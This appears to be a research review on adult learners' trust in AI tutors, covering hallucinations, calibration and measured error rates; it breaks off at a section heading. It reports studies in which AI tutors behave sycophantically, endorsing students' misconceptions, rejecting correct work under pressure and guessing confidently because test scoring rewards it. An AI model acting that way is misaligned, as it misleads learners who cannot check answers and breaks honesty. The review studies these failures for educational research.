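# Adult learners' trust in AI tutors and the risk of wrong answers

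## AI tutors, trust and accuracy: the basic ideas

An AI tutor is a chatbot that gives people explanations, answers or feedback while they study. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to write fluently. Students and workers use AI tutors to understand a concept, find a bug in their code or prepare for an exam.

Tutoring software is much older than chatbots. From the 1970s onwards, researchers mainly built it by writing down a subject's knowledge as rules and symbols, according to *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on adults who learn from flawed AI-generated material. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Newer systems, which extract their knowledge from data, can cover more subjects and let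 learners ask questions more freely, but Li warns that their content is much more likely to be inaccurate or incomplete.

### Three kinds of AI tutor

A *general chatbot*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions on almost any subject and has no link to a particular course. For *Generative AI Usage of University Students*, Walke and Föller (2026) interviewed 11 employed part-time students at a German distance-learning university. The students used general chatbots for both study and work, and nearly all had started asking a chatbot things they would once have looked up on Google. They had to supply the context themselves, and one compared the chatbot to a newborn that needs an introduction to the task every time.

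A *grounded tutor* answers from a chosen set of documents, usually the materials of one course. Software searches those documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its reply from them. Jill Watson, a teaching assistant from a US research institute for adult and online learning, works this way with materials the instructor has approved. Reddig, Morris and colleagues (2026) report in *Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning* that course sections with Jill Watson had higher average grades and better retention than sections without it. Learners seem to like the fit with their course, but in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students on an introductory Python course only slightly preferred their course's own tutor to general chatbots as a learning aid.

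With a *human-approved tutor*, the model drafts each message and a person decides whether the learner sees it. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested this arrangement with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Seventeen tutors read every message the model drafted in maths chats and could approve, edit or replace it. They sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. They stepped in most often to adjust the pace of the conversation, because pupils were losing patience with repeated probing questions. Given the pupils' ages, the trial illustrates the arrangement but is not evidence about adults.

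Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, recommend the same safeguard for universities, with a teacher checking each draft answer. They gave language models 170 real questions from a programming course and found that the best drafts could beat the replies teachers had typically written under time pressure. But a model may still invent something, give a complete solution where a hint would teach more, or use concepts the student has not met yet. The researchers also worry that students who lose trust in the university's own tool after a bad answer may move to a general chatbot, where no teacher has set limits. The drawback of human approval is that someone has to be available to check the answers.

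### Who adult learners are, and who gets studied

An adult learner is anyone aged 18 or over who is studying or training, such as a first-year undergraduate, a nurse on a refresher course or a 50-year-old who has gone back to college. Reddig and colleagues describe adult learning as largely self-directed and tied to practical goals such as a promotion, a credential or a change of career. Many adults study around a job and a family. One participant in the researchers' focus groups described being up at 3 a.m. and having to wait until eight or nine for a reply on the course discussion board.

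Adults often study when no teacher is there to catch an error, and they may not be able to catch it themselves. One working student whom Walke and Föller interviewed said it makes little sense to ask ChatGPT about an unfamiliar topic, because "you simply can't judge" the answer.

Adults may also soon use what they learn. Across the OECD, a group of mostly high-income countries, about half of adults in non-formal job-related learning (courses and training that do not lead to a formal qualification) say their main reason is to do their job better or to find new job opportunities. A wrong rule that might lose an undergraduate a mark could lead a payroll clerk to miscalculate other people's wages.

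Most studies of AI tutors and trust sample university students, and many recruit whoever is easiest to reach (convenience samples). *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) was designed to avoid this second weakness. Working adults get much less attention. Reddig and colleagues cite an earlier review that found research on personalised learning had largely overlooked adult education and workplace training. Yet on average across OECD countries, 37% of adults take part in non-formal job-related learning, while 8% are in formal programmes, which include university degrees.

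Results from undergraduates may not apply to other adult learners. University students usually have lecturers, classmates and exams that can eventually expose a misunderstanding, while a worker who learns alone may have none of these. But an experienced worker may know enough about the field to spot an error that a 19-year-old would miss. It is hard to say in advance which difference matters more, so these results are only a starting point for thinking about other adults.

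### Hallucinations and other kinds of error

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a journal article that does not exist. AI tutors make other kinds of mistake too:

- A *faulty method* is an approach that does not suit the problem, such as a simple-interest formula for a loan with compound interest.
- An *arithmetic slip* is a wrong calculation inside a sound method, such as 17 × 6 = 112.
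- A *misreading* is a mistake about the learner's own work, such as a comment that an essay has no conclusion when it has one.

Researchers define hallucination differently. Qian, Cheng and colleagues, whose *DeanLLM* system reviews AI-generated feedback before students see it, count feedback as hallucination if it misreads the assignment or the student's submission, contradicts itself, or contradicts known facts. Two studies can therefore report different "hallucination rates" for the same set of answers.

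Separating the categories is useful because learners need different things to catch each one. They can catch a misreading by looking at their own work, and an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum. A faulty method is harder to catch because learners are often still learning how to choose the right one. They usually need an outside source to catch an invented fact.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

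Trust is a willingness to depend on a tool's answers while knowing that they may be wrong. Someone who was certain of the answers would not need trust. *Understanding the practices, perceptions, and (dis)trust of generative AI among instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines trust as a willingness to rely on the system and accept the vulnerability that comes with it. Its survey of 178 instructors at one US university also suggests that people can trust and distrust a system at the same time, so distrust is more than a low level of trust. For example, a teacher might use a chatbot's explanation of a concept but distrust the references it supplies.

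Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the learner does with an answer: accept it, check it or reject it. A survey that asks people whether they trust ChatGPT therefore does not measure what they do with its answers. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students who had little trust in AI but used it heavily. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but the wider research on advice from AI also suggests that trust and reliance can differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately.

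Perceived accuracy is the share of a tool's answers that the learner believes to be right. Calibration is how closely a learner's trust in a tool matches the tool's actual accuracy. A learner can be badly calibrated by trusting an inaccurate tool too much or an accurate one too little.

### Four possible outcomes

An answer is either right or wrong, and the learner either accepts or rejects it, perhaps after checking it. That gives four outcomes.

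| | Learner accepts the answer | Learner rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct help, put to use | Under-reliance: correct help, wasted |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error gets through | Detection: the learner stops the error |

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, based an experiment on this grid. Fifty US undergraduates worked through 14 Python problems, each with a recommendation from a chatbot. Eight recommendations were sound, and the other six contained mistakes the researchers had planted. The study measured over-reliance as the percentage of flawed recommendations a student followed, and under-reliance as the percentage of sound ones a student rejected.

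Some researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, to see whether the advice changes it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for people who start with the right answer and switch to the AI's wrong one. This definition excludes beginners who have no answer and accept a wrong one from the AI. The broader definition in the table is more useful for learners, since they normally ask a tutor because they don't have an answer yet.

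Real study sessions do not fit the grid neatly. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorts 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT on quiz questions. In 66 of them, the largest group, the student followed correct guidance and still got the question wrong. In another 46, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect one. Students can evidently accept a right answer without understanding it, and over-reliance is only one way a session can fail.

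### How unnoticed errors add up

A student in the focus groups of Reddig and colleagues described the worst of the four outcomes: "you're given a wrong answer, but you don't realize it". How often this happens depends on two numbers. The error rate is the share of a tool's answers that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of those wrong answers that the learner notices. If learners reject every error they notice and accept everything else, then:

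**share of answers that are wrong and accepted = error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

In an invented example, a learner asks an AI tutor 200 questions over a term, and 5% of the answers, or 10, are wrong. The learner notices 3 of the 10, a detection rate of 30%, and accepts the other 7. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted is 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.035, or 3.5%.

Suppose the learner judges the tutor by experience. The tutor is 95% accurate and gets 10 of 200 answers wrong, but the learner notices only 3 of these errors and thinks it is 98.5% accurate. The learner overestimates its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points because they counted the 7 errors they missed as right answers. A learner who noticed no errors would think the tutor was perfect, whatever its actual accuracy.

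A more accurate tool is therefore not always safer. A second invented tutor gets 20 of 200 answers wrong (10%), but its errors are easy to spot, so the learner notices 16 and accepts 4. The learner perceives this tutor as less accurate than the first, at 92%, but accepts fewer wrong answers from it. So measured error rates are of little use for judging the effect on learning unless detection rates are measured too.

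A well-calibrated learner, whose estimate of a tutor's overall accuracy is correct, can still misjudge individual answers. Suppose that the learner using the first tutor misses 7 errors and also rejects 7 correct answers. The learner has then rejected 10 of the 200 answers (3 wrong and 7 right) and estimates the tutor's accuracy at 95%, which is exactly correct, but has misjudged 14 answers.

In an experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who followed more of a chatbot's flawed recommendations trusted it more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and were more satisfied with it. Their trust in AI before the task did not predict how many flawed recommendations they followed. The researchers suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each missed error makes the tool seem more dependable and the next answer seem less worth checking. The data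 fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. With 50 students and one session, it is equally possible that some students came to like the chatbot early on for other reasons and then stopped looking closely.

Professionals who check answers can also miss errors. After the UK school trial, the LearnLM Team asked the tutors to review the drafts they had edited or rewritten, and they found five factual errors, about 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. That rate is very low, but the review would not have caught errors in the 2,691 drafts that the tutors had sent unchanged.

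## How an AI tutor comes to give a wrong answer

Some wrong answers come from how developers train and test language models, and any learner may receive them. Others depend on the learner. A student who mentions an expected answer or solves a problem in an unusual way can get a wrong reply where another student would get a right one.

### Guessing

Developers build a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. During *post-training*, developers adjust it to give more useful and accurate answers, and track progress with standard tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining creates hallucinations and that the tests then encourage them.

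Prediction works well where text follows a pattern, as spelling does, so large models rarely misspell a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has nothing to generalise from when a birthday appears only once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

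The proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. A pretrained model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it as a sorter by labelling the likelier statements true. If no pattern in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, for example, the sorter makes many mistakes, and the model must then produce false birthdays too. Its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the sorter's error rate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless for predicting text. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Real training text does contain some, and models can repeat them.

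Suppose a trainee pharmacist asks an AI tutor when a regulator approved a rarely used drug. The model's training text contains thousands of sentences giving the year a drug was approved, so the model can easily write a similar one. If the year for this drug appeared once or never in that text, the year in the reply is little better than a guess, though the sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one.

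Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, and even one with a 1% chance earns more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

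OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last row of this table adds a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
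| Score with a one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini does better, but a learner who asked it these 100 questions would get two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones than from the other model.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so "I don't know" is the better reply. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, so answering is better.

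Human ratings are another incentive, besides test scores. In post-training, people often rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers with high ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

The scoring argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions. Some testers also report more than accuracy. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, reports each model's hallucination rate separately from its share of right answers on its AA-Omniscience test.

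### Agreeing with the learner

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured it by changing how a simulated student asked a question. For one question, the right option is "distance decay", the term for the tendency of migration to decrease with distance. The student might simply ask for the answer, or add "Is it push factors?"

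Arvin put 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to five OpenAI models, each in five wordings. In one wording, the student gave no hint. In the others, the student suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, hesitated between the right answer and a wrong one, or hesitated between two wrong ones. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gained up to 14.7 percentage points in accuracy when the student mentioned the right answer and lost up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The wording affected larger models' accuracy less. The gap between the most and least helpful wordings was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 was more sycophantic than GPT-4o, even though it is newer.

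A student's hint can greatly change the probability a model gives each answer. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student suggested C, the probability of B fell to 1% and that of C rose to 98.9%. Hints had much less effect where the model had already given an option a very high or very low probability. A learner's mistaken hunch therefore does the most harm on questions where the model was close to guessing.

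Arvin's models could reply only with a letter, and the student never argued. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how AI tutors respond when a student argues. They scripted dialogues around common misconceptions in six subjects, including physics and economics. The student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes for agreement, and the tutor replies again. The researchers counted a failure when the second reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

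| How the student pushes | GPT-5.2 gives in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeals to feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced jargon out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, the two models failed in 14.1% of 4,529 replies, with almost identical totals. A student who uses the vocabulary of relativity to defend a beginner's mistake in mechanics would be more likely to sway Claude, while one who sounds upset would be more likely to sway GPT-5.2.

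These rates depend on fine judgements, because a tactful correction can be hard to tell from politely giving in. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and judged 520 of the 530 replies to be sycophantic. They also rechecked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10, so the true rate may be higher than 14%. On the other hand, the rate may be too high, because the researchers who made the final rulings were also arguing that the problem is serious. They accept that a tutor may reasonably soften its tone or follow a teacher's conventions, and they count only replies that leave a false belief uncorrected.

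A student can also talk a tutor into rejecting correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen recent models on 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs. In one part of the test, a simulated student presents a correct solution but insists it is wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagree. The models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of these correct solutions on problems they had already solved themselves.

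The models had already found the exact answers to these problems, though a human tutor might also hesitate on hearing that the answer key disagrees. Skill at solving the problems offered only partial protection. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of them but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The test never had the student ask neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

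Researchers still debate the cause of sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci point to post-training on human preferences, which can reward a pleasant conversation over a correction. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that even models able to identify the right answer in isolation may leave a misconception unchallenged when it appears in a realistic question.

### Misjudging the learner's work

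Learners also ask tutors to check their work, which requires following the learner's reasoning. The quickest first step in solving 3(x + 2) = 21 is to divide both sides by 3. Multiplying out the bracket to get 3x + 6 = 21 takes longer but is just as valid, while 3x + 2 = 21 is wrong. A good tutor would praise the first step, accept the second and perhaps mention the shortcut, and correct the third.

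In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this distinction in propositional logic, the study of arguments built from words such as "and", "or" and "if". They took 516 partly finished proofs from the tutoring software of a US undergraduate course. The proofs use only 15 rules, so a program could list every valid next step. Seven models played the student and proposed a step. The models then acted as tutors, labelling each step as optimal, valid but longer, or incorrect, and writing feedback. This produced 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback.

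All seven models did very well on optimal steps and much worse on the rest. Llama 3.3 rejected 91% of the valid but longer steps and approved only 6% of the wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 13% of the valid steps but approved 71% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 39% of the valid steps and approved 29% of the wrong ones. A tutor built on Llama 3.3 would often discourage a student who reasons soundly by an unusual route, while one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro would often leave mistakes uncorrected.

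In one wrong step from the study, put into everyday words, the student knows that "Gina is absent and Bob is present" is false and concludes that Gina and Bob are both present. It only follows that Gina is present or Bob is absent. The tutor congratulated the student on the step. A second tutor, which had the expert solution and the first tutor's feedback, pointed to the right rule but still praised the attempt and did not explain why the step was invalid.

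The choice of model accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the tutors' accuracy. The information the tutors received accounted for less than 1%, although the researchers had expected better information to help. Some tutors received only the expert's next step, others received the full reasoning behind it, and others received that reasoning plus another tutor's feedback to review.

An important weakness of the study is that each model judged steps it had proposed as a student, so a model that mistook a wrong step for a good one may have repeated its mistake. Real students make errors that the tutor would not have made, and those may be easier to catch.

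*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a fixed set of flawed solutions to maths problems, with and without the correct solution for comparison. The best model, Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro, found the step in 55% of school-level solutions without the correct solution and 64% with it. On harder problems, having the correct solution raised its accuracy from 43% to 50%. The test measured only whether models could locate an error, so a tutor could fail it and still warn the learner that something is wrong.

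Models that could solve a problem were little better at finding a student's error in it. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving maths problems, fell from 45% to 30% on the school-level set when it was given the correct solution. When asked to correct a student's work, it often left the original mistake in place and changed later lines to make the final answer right.

Newer models do much better, at least on neatly presented work. Apostolakis and colleagues put one error in each of a set of truss solutions, and all thirteen models found the faulty step at least 90% of the time. But the solutions were typeset, with numbered steps in the standard order, and the error was nearly always in the first or second step. The researchers treat the results as an upper limit because real students submit photographed handwriting, skip steps and make several mistakes at once. Every solution also followed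 the standard method, so the study did not test whether current models would accept a valid but unusual one.

### Inventing sources

When a chatbot invents a reference, it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001.

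A language model can easily predict the format of a reference because its training text contains huge numbers of them, but the author, title and year of a particular paper may appear together only a few times. So when a part-time nursing student asks for three studies on night shifts and medication errors, the model can easily combine a real researcher, a real journal and a likely title into an article that nobody wrote. Asking for three studies adds to the problem, because a reply with one real study and a statement that the model can't name any others looks less complete than a list of three.

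### What grounding can and cannot fix

A grounded tutor typically works like this:

1. Software splits the documents, such as lecture notes or a staff handbook, into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
3. When a learner asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
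4. It gives the model those passages together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes a reply, often with links to the passages.

Suppose a trainee payroll clerk asks how to calculate holiday pay for part-time staff. Without grounding, the model would rely on patterns from its training and might give another employer's rule. Grounding supplies the company's own rule, and the clerk can open the handbook to read the original. It also addresses the problem of invented sources, because the links come from a list of real documents.

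Errors can still occur at each step. The software may put a rule in one passage and its exception in another, or the search may return the rule for full-time staff. The handbook may be out of date. The model may also misread the passage or add a detail from its training, in which case the link leads to a real document that does not support the answer.

Kalai and colleagues note that several studies have found fewer hallucinations in models with search, but ordinary test scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Search also does little to prevent arithmetic slips. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter, so finding a document about the word would not help. A later model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly counted one D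 by spelling the word out in its reasoning.

Grounding may give a model a firmer basis for disagreeing with a learner. If the clerk insists on a wrong rule, the model can cite the handbook to correct it. But none of the sycophancy experiments above tested a tutor with course documents, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Errors in judging a learner's work are harder to fix this way. Reference solutions made almost no difference in the logic study and only modestly improved most models' results in the maths study. A textbook passage shows how to solve a problem, but the tutor still has to work out what the learner did differently and whether it matters.

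Course designers can make feedback depend less on that diagnosis. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), a model used notes written by experts to give students on a spring 2026 course feedback on a quiz question. The notes covered concepts that students might have missed or misunderstood, whichever type of error the model predicted. The model was poor at predicting the type of error, yet fewer than 10% of students got the question wrong, a lower rate than in earlier semesters. Those semesters had different students, so the feedback may not account for the whole improvement.

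## How often AI tutors are wrong

Published error rates for AI tutors range from about one message in 700 to more than two conversations in five. The studies covered different models and subjects, and they also measured errors differently. Some researchers judged single messages, while others judged whole conversations. Some counted only plainly false statements, while others included anything that might confuse a beginner.

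### Worked solutions in algebra and statistics

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains*, gave a December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 75 textbook problems from statistics and three levels of algebra. They gave it no special instructions and kept each reply as a worked solution. Six undergraduates who wrote material for a tutoring system then marked the solutions. A solution failed if its final answer or working was wrong, or if it contained inappropriate language, which none did.

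On average, 24 of the 75 solutions (32%) failed. The rate was 25% in elementary algebra, 27% in college algebra, 29% in statistics and 47% in intermediate algebra. The subject rates are based on few problems. College algebra had only 11, so one more failure would have raised its rate by nine percentage points. The overall rate is more reliable because the six graders agreed almost perfectly.

Every failed solution had both wrong working and a wrong final answer, so a learner with an answer key could have caught them all by checking the answers.

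Pardos and Bhandari removed ChatGPT's faulty solutions, 32% of the total, before showing any to learners. They recruited 274 adults online, with a median age of 36 to 40. Those who could see ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17 percentage points when they repeated a short test, while those who got no worked solutions improved by about 2. The ChatGPT group started from lower scores, so it had more room to improve. The experiment suggests that correct AI solutions can teach adults some maths, but it does not show how the faulty ones would have affected them.

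### Ten answers and a majority vote

Pardos and Bhandari also tried a remedy called self-consistency, which works like a vote:

1. Put the same problem to the model ten times.
2. Group the replies that reach the same final answer.
3. Keep the answer from the largest group, and choose at random if two groups tie.

The error rate fell to 0% in elementary algebra and 2% in both intermediate and college algebra, but only to 13% in statistics. Jill Barshay, who covered the study for The Hechinger Report, a US education news site, thought 13% was still too high for students learning maths.

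The vote works because correct attempts all reach the same answer, while wrong attempts often reach different ones. If a model gets a problem right on 40% of attempts and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will usually be the most common, even though most attempts are wrong.

But if the other 60% of answers all make the same mistake, the right answer wins the vote only about 27% of the time, so voting does worse than asking once. Repeated mistakes of this kind may explain why results improved less in statistics than in algebra, though the researchers did not test that.

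A learner can copy the method by asking the same question in several new chats and taking the most common answer. This suits questions with short answers that are easy to compare, such as a number or a date. It is much less useful for feedback on an essay. It also checks only the final answers, so the explanation that comes with the most common one may still contain a mistake.

### Whole tutoring conversations

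*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) compared worked solutions, which are single replies, with tutoring, which usually involves many. It used five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview.

First, the models attempted 110 college algebra problems. GPT-4 compared their answers with the correct ones from a rule-based tutoring program, and people checked the comparisons. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right on average, ranging from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o.

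Evaluators posed as students and asked each model to tutor them through 30 problems without giving the answer away, which produced 150 conversations. Two reviewers read every conversation and passed it only if all of the model's replies were correct. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the conversations, but only 56.6% were correct throughout. So at least 32% of the conversations had the right final answer but an error elsewhere.

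An AI tutor can get the final answer right and still make mistakes along the way, because it also gives hints, works out intermediate results and comments on each step the student takes. If a model sends 12 replies and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.95¹², or about 54%. An early mistake may not affect the final answer, because the student may ignore a bad hint or the model may recover in a later reply.

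The reviewers saw models miscalculate steps on the way to a right answer, mark correct steps as wrong, and reject students' correct answers. Some of these errors were minor, such as rejecting √4 because the model expected 2, or objecting to the order of the terms in a student's sum. The 56.6% figure includes both these quibbles and false mathematics. But for a learner who is unsure, being told that a correct step is wrong may do as much harm as a miscalculation.

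A good teaching manner did not reliably indicate accuracy, since the models often taught pleasantly and made mistakes in the same conversation. Reviewers rated 90% of the conversations as high-quality tutoring, with clear explanations and encouraging feedback, though a conversation needed only 11 of 20 points to qualify.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o had the highest share of conversations without errors, at 75% averaged over the two reviewers, while the later o1-mini had 50%. With 30 conversations per model, small differences between models mean little. Evaluators who already knew the material took the place of students, to avoid exposing students to wrong guidance, and real students might behave differently.

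### Feedback on a statistics exam

Giving the model the correct answers should help it judge a learner's work. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports a test of this in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich, where most students were in their first term. Seventy students took a 38-question mock exam online. GPT-4 then commented on each answer, using the lecturers' solutions and scoring guidelines.

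One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and flagged anything that was false or might mislead or confuse a first-term student. A colleague checked the flagged comments, and the two settled their few disagreements. They found at least one error in 167 comments, or 7%. The colleague did not reread the unflagged comments, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

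The errors fell unevenly between students:

| Student's answer | Comments | Comments with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

Comments on wrong answers were about four times as likely to be faulty. A student who has just got a question wrong needs the comment most and is probably the least able to spot its faults.

The errors also clustered by question. GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 questions, while 64 of the 167 faulty comments were on just two questions. For one of those two, an earlier question had introduced a new table of data, but GPT-4 kept referring to the old one and told students the wrong quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data). About half the students who answered that question got this false correction.

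A majority vote might not have helped there, because the model kept making the same mistake. But a lecturer who tried a few sample answers to each question before the exam would probably have found the problem.

Some of GPT-4's errors were merely odd. In a few comments on a table of dog and cat owners, it added birds and fish, and in others it put English words in German sentences. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent explanations of the wrong concept, whose errors students are unlikely to notice.

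### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The lowest error rate comes from the UK trial, in which the learners were school pupils, not adults, and human tutors checked every message. The model was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had tuned for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* lists all five factual errors that the tutors found in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts.

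Most of the errors were slips about what the pupil had said or what the question contained. One draft said a pupil had chosen "Certain" when the pupil had chosen "Impossible". Another asked for three numbers when there were two. A third gave 2 as the pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed it to 3. One English message contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

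LearnLM's task was easier than a general chatbot's. The questions were multiple choice, and the software gave the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the right answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The model's instructions were to write short messages, mostly questions, and a question such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?" can hardly be false. The LearnLM Team acknowledges that the results offer limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature.

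The trial's 0.1% error rate also depends on a strict definition of an error. The tutors made about a third (33.6%) of their edits and rewrites for "factual or contextual clarity", which affected roughly 310 drafts, or 9% of the total. Most of these drafts were probably just unclear, but some might have counted as errors in Munich, where the researchers flagged anything that could confuse a beginner. The trial's 0.1% and Munich's 7% therefore do not measure the same thing.

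The trial also measured learning. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform provided a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. The trial randomly assigned pupils to hints or chats, and it also randomized the type of chat.

| Type of help | Right on retrying the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
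| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The results also reflect LearnLM working under human supervision. Because the supervising tutors corrected the errors they noticed, the trial cannot show how those errors would have affected pupils.

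Even a very low error rate adds up over time. *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a commentary from No More Marking, an organisation that assesses pupils' writing, applies the trial's 0.14% error rate to a school year of unsupervised tutoring. With 50 messages a lesson and five lessons a week for 35 weeks, a pupil would read 8,750 messages, about 12 of which would contain an error. The commentary adds that teachers often learn of their mistakes because a few puzzled pupils put up their hands, and that chatbots need some equivalent.

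### Comparing the rates

| Study | Model | What the graders judged | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5 | One worked solution | Wrong answer or working | 32% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Five OpenAI models | A whole conversation | Any incorrect reply | 43% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 with the lecturers' solutions | One comment on an exam answer | Anything false or misleading | 7% |
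| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM with the right answers | One short message | Plain factual errors | 0.1% |

The average student in Munich received 2.4 faulty comments over the 38 questions. If the errors had fallen at random, a run of 12 comments would have contained at least one error about 58% of the time, so a session of that length would have been no more likely to be free of errors than the algebra conversations. The table therefore doesn't show steady progress, even though the Munich comments look far more reliable than the algebra conversations.

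The information the models had also varied between studies. ChatGPT 3.5 had only the problem, while GPT-4 in Munich and LearnLM had the correct answers. Adults who study with a general chatbot usually have no answer key to give it, so their situation is closer to the top half of the table.

These models are all several generations old. Current ones solve textbook problems much more reliably, as the truss tests of Apostolakis and colleagues showed, though some still rejected correct work when a student doubted it. The rates above are better treated as a record of what learners encountered between 2023 and 2025 than as an estimate for a chatbot in late 2026.

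### Current models and the "hallucination rate"

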